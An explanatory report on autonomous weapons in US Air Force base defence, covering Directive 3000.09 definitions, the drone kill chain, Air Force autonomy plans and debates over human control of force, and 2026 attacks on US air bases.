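# Autonomous weapons in air base security: why air forces rely more on autonomy, and who controls the use of force

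## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what does securing an air base involve?

An autonomous weapon is one that, after a person switches it on, can select and attack a target with no further human action. Air base security means protecting an airfield and its aircraft, fuel, buildings and people from intruders on the ground and from drones and missiles overhead. The US Air Force has said since 2010 that it wants to use autonomous systems far more in nearly everything it does, and in base defence that aim raises the question of whether a machine may use force.

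People who argue about that question often use the same words to mean different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complains that in Washington, too, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, while the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025) pushes to build AI into weapons.

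### The definitions

The usual reference for US forces is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered a further update within 90 days. Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and engaging it means using a weapon against it, lethal or not. Software that detects a drone has therefore not selected a target until it marks the drone as the thing to shoot at.

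A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify possible targets and alert the operator to them. Once the operator has chosen, it may rank the chosen targets, time the shot and steer a missile through its last seconds of flight. The Department of Defense also counts some missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only what the operator chose.

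An operator may select several targets at once, but they must be a particular group, such as a certain flight of enemy aircraft, and not just a model of aircraft. At an air base, an operator who marks the five drones now crossing the north fence has selected targets. If the operator instead sets the system to shoot down every drone of a certain make, that selects only a type, and a weapon that then finds and attacks such drones by itself is autonomous.

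The directive also describes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which a person monitors. That person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. Such a weapon is still autonomous under the directive because it selects and attacks targets without waiting for the supervisor. But jamming or degraded communications, both of which the Pentagon lists among the things that can go wrong, may cut the supervisor off from the weapon when someone needs to stop it.

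Officials and journalists often describe human control in terms of a decision "loop" instead. The Congressional Research Service matches a human "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones and "out of the loop" to full autonomy. It contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive treats supervision as one form of autonomy. If the person does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does.

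The shorthand is useful but imprecise, because it doesn't specify which decision the person takes part in. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but did not say whether each shot at a drone counts as one.

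### One drone on its way to a runway

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a threat to stopping it. Suppose a small drone is flying towards the runway of an air base.

Guards or sensors have to detect the drone. A guard may hear its motor or see it against the sky. A radar may pick up its echo, a radio receiver its control signal, or a microphone its sound, and software can then distinguish it from birds and passing traffic. No single sensor is enough. For example, a radio receiver can't detect a drone that flies a stored route and transmits nothing.

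Tracking means linking successive detections of a drone into a path and estimating where it will be a few seconds later. A person can track one drone by keeping a camera on it with a joystick, but tracking twenty takes software.

Identification is harder, because the drone could belong to an attacker, a hobbyist, the base itself or a contractor inspecting a roof. An operator can study the video, check the flying schedule and call the control tower. Software can compare the drone's shape, movement and radio signal with a library of known types. Airspace rules help both. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory on how existing doctrine applies to bases, describes a "base defense zone", an area of sky no larger than the reach of the base's short-range weapons. Aircraft entering or leaving the zone follow set procedures, so one that ignores them stands out, though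 it may still belong to a lost hobbyist.

The next step is deciding whether to use force against this drone, and the directive's categories differ in how that decision is made. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the drone as a target, perhaps on the software's recommendation. In an operator-supervised system, the software selects the drone and attacks unless the operator stops it. In a system without a supervisor, the software selects and attacks the drone, and nobody is in a position to stop it. The operator or software making the decision must also choose which weapon to use and determine what lies beneath or behind the drone.

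A guard can engage the drone by aiming and firing a shotgun. A machine can also aim, choose when to fire and guide the shot. A weapon that does all of this is still semi-autonomous if a person picked the target. Afterwards, a person or a sensor checks whether the drone is down. If it is still flying, the later steps begin again.

On this account, autonomy is a property of a machine's functions, not of the whole machine. A robot that patrols a fence on its own but carries only a camera has plenty of autonomy, but it is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover it. A gun bolted to a concrete post may be an autonomous weapon even though it cannot move. Sophistication is also a poor guide to whether a weapon is autonomous. A crude gun that fires at anything approaching above a set speed is autonomous, while an advanced missile that recognises its target from an image is semi-autonomous if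 a person chose that target. Some weapons have both modes, so changing a setting moves them from one category to the other.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the directive's test "functional, not physical". They complain that people still apply it to the object that delivers the force, such as the drone or the munition. They argue that software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can itself select and engage targets, and they want the definition to name it. A test based on who selects the target arguably covers such software already, but their point applies well to air bases. The radar may be on a mast, the software in a control room and the gun beside the runway, so inspecting only the gun would reveal little about who decides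 to fire it.

### Guarding the ground

Securing an air base has two halves, traditionally handled by different people. The security forces, the Air Force's military police and base guards, handle the ground. They have more than 38,000 members and are the service's largest career field, according to Dinkins in *Optimizing Security Forces Operations Using Risk-Based Strategies*. They control entry at the gates, patrol the base and answer calls about anything from domestic disputes to shootings. They also guard restricted areas, the inner enclosures that hold the aircraft and equipment the Air Force ranks as most important. Fences, alarm sensors and cameras surround these areas to detect intruders and delay them until an armed response team arrives.

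Dinkins, a senior master sergeant, thinks Air Force policy ties too many guards to these enclosures, sometimes leaving only one patrol to police the rest of a base. Intruders have also got through the perimeter at Joint Base Andrews, outside Washington, entering highly secure areas and even boarding aircraft reserved for senior US leaders.

An attacker on the ground can also strike from well outside the fence, using a mortar or a weapon that can hit an aircraft as it lands. Air Force planners therefore plan around a "base security zone", the surrounding area from which an enemy could attack the base or the aircraft using it. The base commander may have no authority over much of that land.

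Security forces run the defence from a control room called the base defense operations center. In the U.S. Air Force advisory, the base commander also directs the base's own air defences through this room, so the same few people can receive a fence alarm and the track of an approaching drone at the same time. Ground and air defence have also begun to share staff. Dinkins reports that many security forces units operate counter-drone equipment with the people they already have, and may get no extra posts for it.

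### Defending the air above it

Air threats to a base vary widely in speed and altitude. Dahm (2024), in *Fighting the Air Base*, expects a Chinese attack on US bases to combine ballistic missiles from high altitude, hypersonic glide vehicles (fast, manoeuvring weapons that arrive lower and with less warning), cruise missiles and propeller-driven drones that crash into their targets. These might arrive together from several directions. A few hobby-sized drones over a base in peacetime are a far smaller problem, but they can also halt flights there.

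Bases have relied mainly on the Army for defence against the larger threats. Its air defence units operate THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude; Patriot, which engages both aircraft and missiles; and several shorter-range systems. Navy destroyers can add protection against ballistic missiles. Point defence protects one limited area, such as an airfield, with weapons placed nearby. Hardened shelters, camouflage and decoys also help protect bases, and they involve no decision to fire.

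In a war zone, the area air defense commander controls the air defense battle and has sole charge of the authority to identify an aircraft as hostile, commit a weapon to it and engage it. That officer can delegate these powers to a base commander, who may then use the base's own weapons inside the base defense zone. The powers correspond closely to the last three steps of the kill chain, so a human chain of responsibility already exists for each step that might be automated. The arrangement is more complicated inside the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration has to approve any closure of airspace and the U.S. Air Force warns that coordination with civil agencies can delay a response.

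A 1984 memorandum of understanding between the US Army and Air Force made defending air bases against air attack a joint responsibility worldwide and gave the Army the primary role. Computer simulations at the time suggested that the first week of a Soviet attack on US air bases in Europe would cut sorties, or combat flights, by 40 percent and destroy up to 40 percent of the deployed aircraft on the ground. The memorandum also allowed the Air Force to acquire its own point defences if resources for the Army's part fell short. Many in the Air Force believe that air base air defence is the Army's job alone, a misconception that the advisory traces partly to this memorandum.

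The Air Force did have a small one from June 1984 to January 1996, when security police at two bases in South Korea, Kunsan and Osan, operated shoulder-fired Stinger missiles. Meanwhile the Cold War ended, and US aircraft flew from bases that nobody was bombing. The services never renewed the 1984 agreement, which Dahm writes expired "unnoticed" in the 1990s.

People disagree about what should replace it. Dahm, an analyst at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, wants new agreements under which the Army supplies short- and medium-range defences near air bases. If that proves impractical, he would have Congress move the money to the Air Force. The non-binding advisory tells future commanders of small, scattered bases not to assume that the other services' defences will be available or sufficient. If they follow that advice, the base's own people will do more of the air defence work.

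### What stops the target, and what kind of force it is

An effector is anything that stops a target. Guns fire bullets or shells, some of which burst close to the target. Surface-to-air missiles home in on the target, but a single Patriot missile costs $3.8 million, by Dahm's figures, which is too expensive to suit use against cheap drones. Interceptor drones ram another drone, catch it in a net or explode beside it. Jammers drown out the radio link or satellite navigation signal that a drone depends on. Lasers burn a hole in the target or blind its camera, and must stay on it for some seconds. High-power microwave weapons disrupt or destroy electronics and can affect several drones in one burst. Against people, guards have firearms and may also have equipment such as loudspeakers, dazzling lights, irritant sprays and stun devices.

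Air base defenses differ in the kind of force they apply. Lethal force is likely to kill a person, while non-lethal force is meant to stop or repel someone with little risk of death or lasting injury. Force is also either kinetic, meaning it works by impact or blast, or non-kinetic, meaning it does not. A rubber bullet is kinetic and non-lethal. Jamming a drone is non-kinetic because it acts on signals, and it harms nobody directly, though the drone may fall on someone.

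Directive 3000.09 covers all of these, and its definition of an autonomous weapon system does not include the word "lethal", although commentators often add it. A jammer that selects drones and attacks their signals by itself can therefore be an autonomous weapon under the directive, even though most public debate about "lethal autonomous weapons" leaves it out. A device that breaks into a drone's control link and takes over the drone is harder to classify, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. The Department of Defense also separates targets into people and materiel, meaning equipment, so a stun device used on a person at the gate falls into a different category from a cannon fired at an uncrewed drone, even though the stun device is far weaker.

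## Why does the Air Force say it needs far more autonomy?

The US Air Force at first wanted more autonomy largely to get more out of the people and money it had. About once a decade since 1945, the service has set out the science and technology it should pursue next. The 2010 edition, *Technology Horizons*, looked ahead to 2030. Its main finding was that the service could gain capability, save manpower and cut costs by using autonomous systems far more in "essentially all aspects of Air Force operations". The Air Force wanted more of these systems and wanted each to do more without help.

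This claim was about what engineers could achieve, without predicting that they would. The working groups behind it covered air, space, cyber and the links between them, not base defence in particular. But the reasons given for it have shaped arguments about autonomy ever since, including those about guarding bases.

### Three gains promised in 2010

The capability argument starts from human limits. Technology was producing more data than people could absorb and requiring faster decisions than they could make. The Air Force expected people to become the weakest component in a wide range of systems by 2030. It considered autonomy as one remedy, along with drugs and implants to improve memory or alertness, and genetic modification. Lyle reports in *Air Force's 'Technology Horizons' makes science fiction a reality* that Werner Dahm, then the service's chief scientist (not the Dahm of the Mitchell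 Institute), gave the example of future aircraft that would sense damage from enemy fire, work out what they could still do and replan their missions.

Werner Dahm used the air operations center, the headquarters that runs an air campaign, as an example of how autonomy could reduce the need for manpower. Several hundred people there helped assemble the daily air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft. If software took over many of the steps, the Air Force could deploy fewer people. The same reasoning would apply to guards who spend their shifts watching cameras or driving along a fence.

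The cost argument depends heavily on the manpower argument. Each job that software takes over saves a salary and, at an overseas base, the cost of housing, transporting and protecting a worker. Most of these savings disappear if a machine needs as many people to run it as it replaces. The Air Force later hoped for other savings, such as cheaper aircraft maintenance.

The service said that all three gains depended on finding a way to show that highly autonomous systems work properly. Engineers do this through verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need. An adaptive system can face so many combinations of inputs that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a base defence system's decision depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a drone is transmitting or whether a helicopter is due. Those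 facts can combine in 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, ways. At a thousand tests a second, trying each combination once would take about 35 years. A real system also has to deal with quantities such as speed, and with the order in which things happen.

The Air Force called highly autonomous systems "inherently unverifiable by today's methods", so it could certify only relatively low levels of autonomy for use, even if engineers could build more. When Air & Space Forces Magazine asked Werner Dahm where he would spend extra research money, he named this problem as the highest priority. The service also worried that rivals might gain an advantage by fielding highly autonomous systems without certifying them. It used that worry to argue for research on verification, but an impatient commander could just as easily use it to argue for skipping the tests.

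### Jamming, danger and numbers

In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), Mica Endsley, a later U.S. Air Force chief scientist, again argued that autonomy could lower manning costs. She added other benefits, including longer range, faster action in urgent operations and systems that keep working when something fails. The document is advice from the chief scientist's office and does not set Air Force policy.

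One of her reasons was jamming. In 2015, pilots steered most of the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft by hand or gave them a series of points to fly to. This requires a two-way radio link, so that the pilot can receive the aircraft's sensor data and send it instructions. If an enemy jams the link, the aircraft may be unable to do anything useful unless it can navigate and carry out its task on its own.

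This argument is weaker for a base's fixed defences, because a gun beside the runway can receive orders through a buried cable. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, although a bomb may cut it. The argument is stronger for a robot patrolling the far side of a large base or an interceptor drone chasing its target, but even there, jamming is mainly a reason to let the machine steer itself. Letting it choose targets needs a separate justification. Endsley herself quoted the Pentagon's rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not pick new targets when it loses contact with its operator.

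Endsley also wanted autonomous aircraft to go where crews would be in great danger. On the ground, she suggested robotic vehicles to deliver supplies and to survey and repair runways. A runway may have unexploded weapons on it after a missile attack, so using a machine could spare a repair crew considerable risk. The second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) also listed protecting airmen among the main benefits of autonomy. Because remote control already takes the crew out of the aircraft, autonomy adds protection mainly where remote control doesn't work, or where the remote operators would themselves be within the enemy's reach.

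The second volume also reflected the Air Force's turn from counterterrorism to "near-peer" rivals, meaning states with forces comparable to its own. Zacharias and colleagues thought that small improvements to decades-old ideas would no longer be enough against these rivals.

Such a rival can build weapons in large numbers. An air force that tries to match it with uncrewed aircraft soon runs out of people to fly them if each aircraft needs its own crew. If one person can direct five aircraft, the same crews can operate five times as many. Autonomy is then a way to field a bigger force, whereas in 2010 much of its appeal was that it might let a smaller force do the same work.

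The Department of the Air Force (2024) made this argument in a report to Congress about what the Air Force and Space Force should look like in 2050. Frank Kendall, then its secretary, discussed the report publicly in January 2025. The department wanted to reverse the American tendency to buy small numbers of very expensive systems. It also compared a commander giving a computer more authority to a supervisor giving an employee more responsibility after their performance improves. If US forces refused to give computers more authority, the department expected them to fall behind adversaries who adapted more quickly.

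The comparison is imperfect because a supervisor has usually watched the employee do similar work and can start with small jobs, while a weapon that defends a base may never have faced a real mass attack before it has to stop one. Its record in exercises may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform.

According to the report, air forces that depend on a few easily targeted forward airfields "will not be viable in 2050, and may not be viable today". The department's main answers were to spread out and conceal its forces, and to strike from farther away. Autonomous aircraft suit that plan but don't remove the problem, because they also need somewhere to land, refuel and rearm. Spreading aircraft over many small bases also gives the Air Force many more places to guard.

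### The plans of 2026

Troy Meink, the current Secretary of the Air Force, said in October 2026 that "the only way we're going to meet the threat is with autonomous systems," according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force targets MMA Reaper successor prototypes in 2028*. He was discussing the Massed Modular Aircraft, a planned successor to the MQ-9 Reaper, which he called "the autonomous bomber". The Reaper is a remotely piloted aircraft that the Air Force uses for surveillance and air strikes. The Air Force wants operational prototypes of the new drone in 2028, 100 aircraft by 2029 and 500 by 2032. It expects to pay about $10 million for each, not counting sensors and weapons, or about $5 billion for 500. Meink acknowledged that the plan depends heavily on what Congress will fund.

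Pentagon leaders also point to how many drones adversaries build. In a June 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems each year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs*. Most of these are presumably small and cheap, so the figure is a better guide to what might attack a base than to how many large combat drones the Air Force should buy. The memo put one official in charge of most of the Pentagon's smaller drones, along with its ground robots, autonomy software and counter-drone systems.

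On September 30 Hegseth went further and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. In his view, cheap computing, AI and commercial manufacturing have spread low-cost precision weapons around the world, and US forces now need "both quality and quantity". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that the Pentagon last created a command of this kind in 2019, for space.

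*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that requires the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027. The command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Each service, including the Air Force, is to set up a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

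The command is still a proposal. Vincent writes that a new command must be authorized by law, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law but must notify Congress. The article adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers. However, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had indicated that the plan could face difficulty. The office Hegseth set up in June is already at work, so it may affect what bases receive well before any new command does.

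### Drones that fly with fighters

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed, armed jet that flies alongside a crewed fighter and takes tasks from the fighter's pilot. In 2015, Endsley told reporters that drones able to escort fighters this way were five to ten years off, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Autonomous Horizons*. The CCA's makers planned to fly their prototypes in 2025, at the end of that range.

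In June 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42 and to Anduril for the FQ-44, four months ahead of schedule according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Together the two companies are to build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Endsley's estimate was therefore about right for a flying prototype but too optimistic for a fleet ready to fight.

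Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, reports that the Air Force now wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032, more than it had recently planned. The overall goal is 1,000, the same figure the department used for planning in 2024.

At the target price of roughly $20 million each, 500 aircraft would cost about $10 billion. For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force has asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs and another $150 million towards the following year's purchases, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The $996.5 million would buy about 50 aircraft if it paid for nothing else. To reach 500 by the end of 2032, the makers would have to deliver more than 80 a year on average from 2027, so budgets would have to rise well above this first large request.

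In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A, the prototype of Anduril's aircraft, in flight. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot sent broad orders, which the drone's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force did not disclose which tasks. The flight showed that a pilot can direct one drone without steering it, but the argument from numbers requires one pilot to direct several drones while also flying a fighter in combat. As of its 2024 report, the department had not decided how many CCAs should accompany each crewed aircraft.

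The software is also less settled than the aircraft. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) explains that the Air Force buys the two separately so that it can update the software quickly. When it ordered the aircraft, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were still competing to supply the main autonomy software, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Buying the two separately clearly helps if one company's product disappoints. But frequent updates may make Werner Dahm's problem worse, because testers have to show that each new version still behaves properly.

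CCAs are unlikely to deliver the cost reductions of 2010 directly. They fly with crewed fighters, so they raise total costs unless the Air Force buys fewer fighters as a result. They do make it cheaper to add another armed aircraft, since a new crewed fighter costs several times as much as a CCA.

### Does autonomy save people?

There is less evidence that autonomy saves manpower. Remotely piloted aircraft are a reason for caution, because they still need a pilot, who works from a ground station. A Reaper normally has a crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. Endsley also includes analysts and commanders on the ground in the wider team behind such aircraft.

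The Reaper can stay up much longer than a person can concentrate, so its crews work in shifts. A week has 168 hours. If each person spends 40 of them at the controls, filling one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people, and filling two takes 8.4. Those figures exclude leave, training, maintenance and the analysts who study the video. The Reaper shows that an uncrewed aircraft can need a large crew, but it is not a fair test of autonomy because people control most of what it does.

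Automation doesn't reliably reduce workload either. Drawing on decades of research, Endsley wrote that designers often introduce it for that purpose and often fail. In aviation, it tends to add work during takeoff and landing, when pilots are already busy, and remove it in mid-flight, when they have less to do. It also replaces visible tasks, such as moving a control, with mental ones, such as figuring out what the software is doing. She advised improving the displays and controls first, then automating only where necessary and at the lowest level that would do the job.

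That pattern matters for staffing because a crew has to be large enough for its busiest moments. If a base's control room needs one person on a quiet night and six during an attack, the base can use a smaller crew only if automation reduces the work during an attack, not just on quiet nights.

The Air Force's later plans call for more people in some fields. Zacharias and colleagues wanted the service to have ten times as many AI staff within four years. In 2024 the department expected the Space Force, then about 10,000 strong, to grow to several times that size by 2050, "even with the integration of AI and automation". It expected the Air Force's cyber units to multiply too. These plans suggest that the service would give other work to any people freed by autonomy, so the payroll might not shrink. They don't prove that autonomy fails to save labour, because the department wanted these forces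 to do much more than they do now.

The closest evidence from the bases themselves comes from unarmed camera drones that help guards patrol. A drone waits in a dock, takes off when a sensor raises an alarm and sends video to an operator, who can check for a deer or a fallen branch before sending anyone. The Washington Examiner's *US military sites deploy drones for security as recruitment fluctuates* (2026) reports that officials and security experts see the drones as adding to guards, not replacing them. According to the article, though, bases may cut or reassign some perimeter patrols, and they will need drone operators, video analysts and cybersecurity specialists. The article gives no figures for guards before and after the drones arrived, and it relies heavily on information from Skydio, a company that sells them.

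One unit in the article, the 133rd Security Forces Squadron from Minnesota, had eight airmen trained to use Skydio drones in 2023. That figure doesn't show how many patrols the drones made unnecessary. Dinkins writes that many units run counter-drone equipment with the people they already had, so the equipment has added to their duties.

Autonomous drones could reduce the number of guards a base needs, but only if they replace patrols. Suppose a base keeps one drone operator on duty around the clock, which takes 4.2 people, and adds two maintainers, for a total of 6.2. A two-person patrol that runs around the clock takes 8.4. If the drones allow the commander to stop one such patrol, the base saves about two people. If the commander keeps every patrol, because a drone can't arrest anyone and might not be able to fly in a storm, the base needs about six more. The result improves if one operator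 can look after many drones, which is possible only if each drone needs little attention.

Drones that merely add to a guard force can still be worth having when recruits are scarce. The Army missed its recruiting target by 25 percent in 2022 and by 10 percent in 2023. Recruitment rose across the services in fiscal 2025, which weakens this argument for the moment.

### Who decides on force?

In 2015, Endsley said that people had to make the decisions on the use of force. She called this "a fundamental requirement", in keeping with Pentagon directives, and told reporters that the Air Force had "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons. In *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems*, the U.S. Air Force's announcement of her document, she added that operators should be responsible for decisions and that their systems should help them decide.

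Endsley accepted from the start that a system may have to act alone when a person has no time to take part, for example in defence against an incoming missile. The system should then show clearly what it is doing, and the person should be able to override it. For an air base under attack, this exception to her limit could cover many of the most important decisions.

Endsley's statement was stricter than an earlier Air Force forecast, so the Air Force did not start from a strict position and steadily abandon it. Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions* quotes that forecast for 2047, in which people would increasingly be "on the loop" and advances in AI would let systems make combat decisions, within legal and policy limits, "without necessarily requiring human input".

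By January 2025 the emphasis had shifted back towards supervision. Kendall said that decisions would happen at machine speed and that "humans will have to oversee them", according to GovCIO Media's *Air Force Chief*. In its report, the department expected AI to make crucial decisions in cyber and electronic warfare "with no possibility of human intervention". Endsley had also wanted autonomy in both fields, because people react too slowly, but with a manual override. Whether people can override the system matters at an air base, because jamming a drone is electronic warfare and can also count as using a weapon.

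Kendall wanted people to keep making some decisions about force. In his report, he insisted that autonomous systems must be reliable and obey the law of armed conflict, and he did not expect them to replace human operators completely. He also thought crewed fighters would manage formations of CCAs "for the foreseeable future", according to DefenseScoop's *SECAF Kendall, looking out to 2050, predicts war winners will be combatants*. He said the service had yet to solve the tough problem of how people and machines should share decisions.

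In 2026 the Air Force still calls the CCA "semi-autonomous", and the pilot is supposed to make the higher-level tactical decisions. How much control this gives the pilot over targets depends on how specific those decisions are. A pilot who orders the CCA to attack a particular aircraft has chosen the target, but if the order is to keep hostile aircraft out of an area, the software may choose which aircraft to attack.

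The limit on force has loosened since 2015, at least in what leaders say. Endsley wanted a person to decide when to use force, with exceptions for emergencies, while Kendall spoke more often of human oversight. Neither of their documents is binding, so they show a change in what leaders expect, which is clearest for the fastest-moving situations.

Verification, the limit Werner Dahm identified, has improved less. Endsley still counted it among the challenges in 2015, and in its 2024 report the department treated reliability as something it had yet to ensure. The Air Force has nevertheless begun to buy combat drones in quantity, and is using data from the October flight to continue testing the software that will control them.

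## Do drone and missile attacks leave people enough time to decide?

Endsley's exception to human control covered attacks that leave a person no time to take part. Such attacks are the most persuasive reason for letting machines use force at an air base. How often the exception would apply depends on how far away the defenders first see an attack, how many weapons arrive together and how long a person takes to approve each shot. It also depends on what else protects the base, because a commander whose aircraft can survive a few hits has less reason to give up human approval to stop every drone.

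### Aircraft hit on the ground

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched small explosive drones from trucks deep inside Russia at bombers parked in the open. They controlled the drones over civilian mobile phone networks, according to the Mitchell Institute (2026). Garrett Aziz, who helped set up the Air Force's test laboratory for base defence, writes in *ACE's Defensive Blind Spot* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) that the attack damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft at four bases, a loss of about $7 billion.

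American bases came under heavier attack the following year, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at US bases across the Middle East. On March 1 a drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. By the middle of the month a missile strike had damaged five refuelling aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Satellite pictures had shown tankers parked close together in the open there, according to The Aviationist's *Iranian Attack on Prince Sultan Air Base Reportedly Struck U.S. KC-135s* (2026).

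On March 27 Iran hit Prince Sultan again, with missiles and drones together. The attack injured more than ten service members, two of them seriously, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Key E-3 AWACS Damaged in Iranian Attack on Saudi Air Base*. It also wrecked an E-3 Sentry, an AWACS (airborne warning and control system) aircraft that spots incoming attacks and helps direct the air battle. The Air Force had only 16 E-3s. *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the aircraft as damaged, but photographs described in *Images Show E-3 Sentry Totally Destroyed From Iranian Strike* (Rogoway, 2026) show the rear fuselage completely burned out.

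A ceasefire in April did not last. Turan's (2026) *3 missiles struck US base in Jordan within 24 hours* reports that three ballistic missiles struck Muwaffaq Salti Air Base within 24 hours in July, and that one hit housing units where troops were sleeping. Three soldiers died. In September another strike on the same base lightly damaged eight F-15 fighters and severely damaged an A-10 attack aircraft. In November, after about two months of quiet, Iran's army said it had sent drones against Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, and Kuwait's army reported intercepting drones, according to Gulf News' *Iran fires on US airbase in Kuwait, several times at Bahrain*.

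An Associated Press analysis of satellite images found that more than 115 strikes had damaged 26 bases and other sites by the end of August, with at least 30 strikes on Ali Al Salem alone (*Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, ABC News, 2026). The Congressional Research Service counts 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war by early October. Strikes on bases destroyed or damaged at least 15 of them: the five tankers, the E-3, the eight F-15s and the A-10.

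These losses prove that air bases are vulnerable, but they are much weaker evidence that people decide too slowly. At Muwaffaq Salti the sirens sounded before the first missile landed, and several people were hurt on their way to shelter, so the sensors had detected the attack. A US official told Turse (2026), in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, that Iran got through by mixing drones with advanced ballistic missiles. The same official said that Patriot and THAAD interceptors had run so low that US forces were letting some missiles through when a strike seemed unlikely to endanger American lives. Faster approval would not have supplied more interceptors. Rationing them also adds a decision, because someone has to judge where a missile will land and who is there, or write a rule in advance for doing so.

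Little information is public because US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has refused to discuss most of the damage. Slow decisions may have contributed to some of these losses. The clearest public case of human failure is the earlier drone attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, where soldiers did not recognise the threat on their radar.

### The Air Force moves to defend its own bases

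General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, acknowledged in September 2026 that the service's lack of its own base defences had been a factor in the destruction (Altman, 2026, *Air Force Announces New Plans To Take Over Defending Its Own Bases*). On September 14 he announced a "point defense weapons system" that would combine kinetic and non-kinetic weapons, and a new career field for the airmen who would run it. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Air Force to stand up point defense career field* that the career field should be operational within two years.

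Wilsbach wants base defence to stop being a "side hustle". The Air Force had already formed trial units of about 20 enlisted airmen from aviation and battle-management jobs and was giving them about three weeks of training, according to Campbell (2026) in *Air Force creates new career field to defend bases from drones*. The Air Force has not said which weapons the new specialists will operate. In the meantime, Mullikin, in *Adapting to aerial threats*, describes a two-week course that travelling instructors teach at bases around the country. Until about 2028, then, many of the people who decide whether to fire on a drone will have had two or three weeks of training.

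The Mitchell Institute found that the security forces who staff base defense operations centers lack skills such as airspace control and working out how an interceptor can meet its target. It wants air battle managers, who do this work on AWACS aircraft, to join them. An experienced controller may recognise in seconds what takes a novice a minute, so some of the delay that automation would remove comes from a lack of training.

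Planned spending on air base defence began to grow before the war with Iran. The Air Force planned to spend $836 million on air base air defence systems in fiscal 2026, about five times the $164 million planned for 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Of this, $518 million was for defences against small drones and $318 million for defences against missiles. Spiderweb had prompted Pentagon officials to rush counter-drone systems to US bases. The 2026 plan, however, included only eight counter-drone systems and 18 missile defence systems. Masao Dahlgren, a missile defence analyst at CSIS, welcomed the increase but doubted that the planned non-kinetic weapons would be enough to stop an attack.

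Several authors want the Air Force to go further and take over defence against drones and missiles, which has mostly been the Army's job. *Air Force Under Fire* (Ferris, 2025) asks Congress to fund Air Force defences against small drones and cruise missiles, to fill the gaps that the Army leaves. RAND's *Reimagining Air Base Defense in an Era of Drones and Strategic Inflection* (2026) argues that the old arrangements between the two services are failing, particularly against small drones. The Mitchell Institute wants the Air Force to take primary responsibility and calls the Army complacent.

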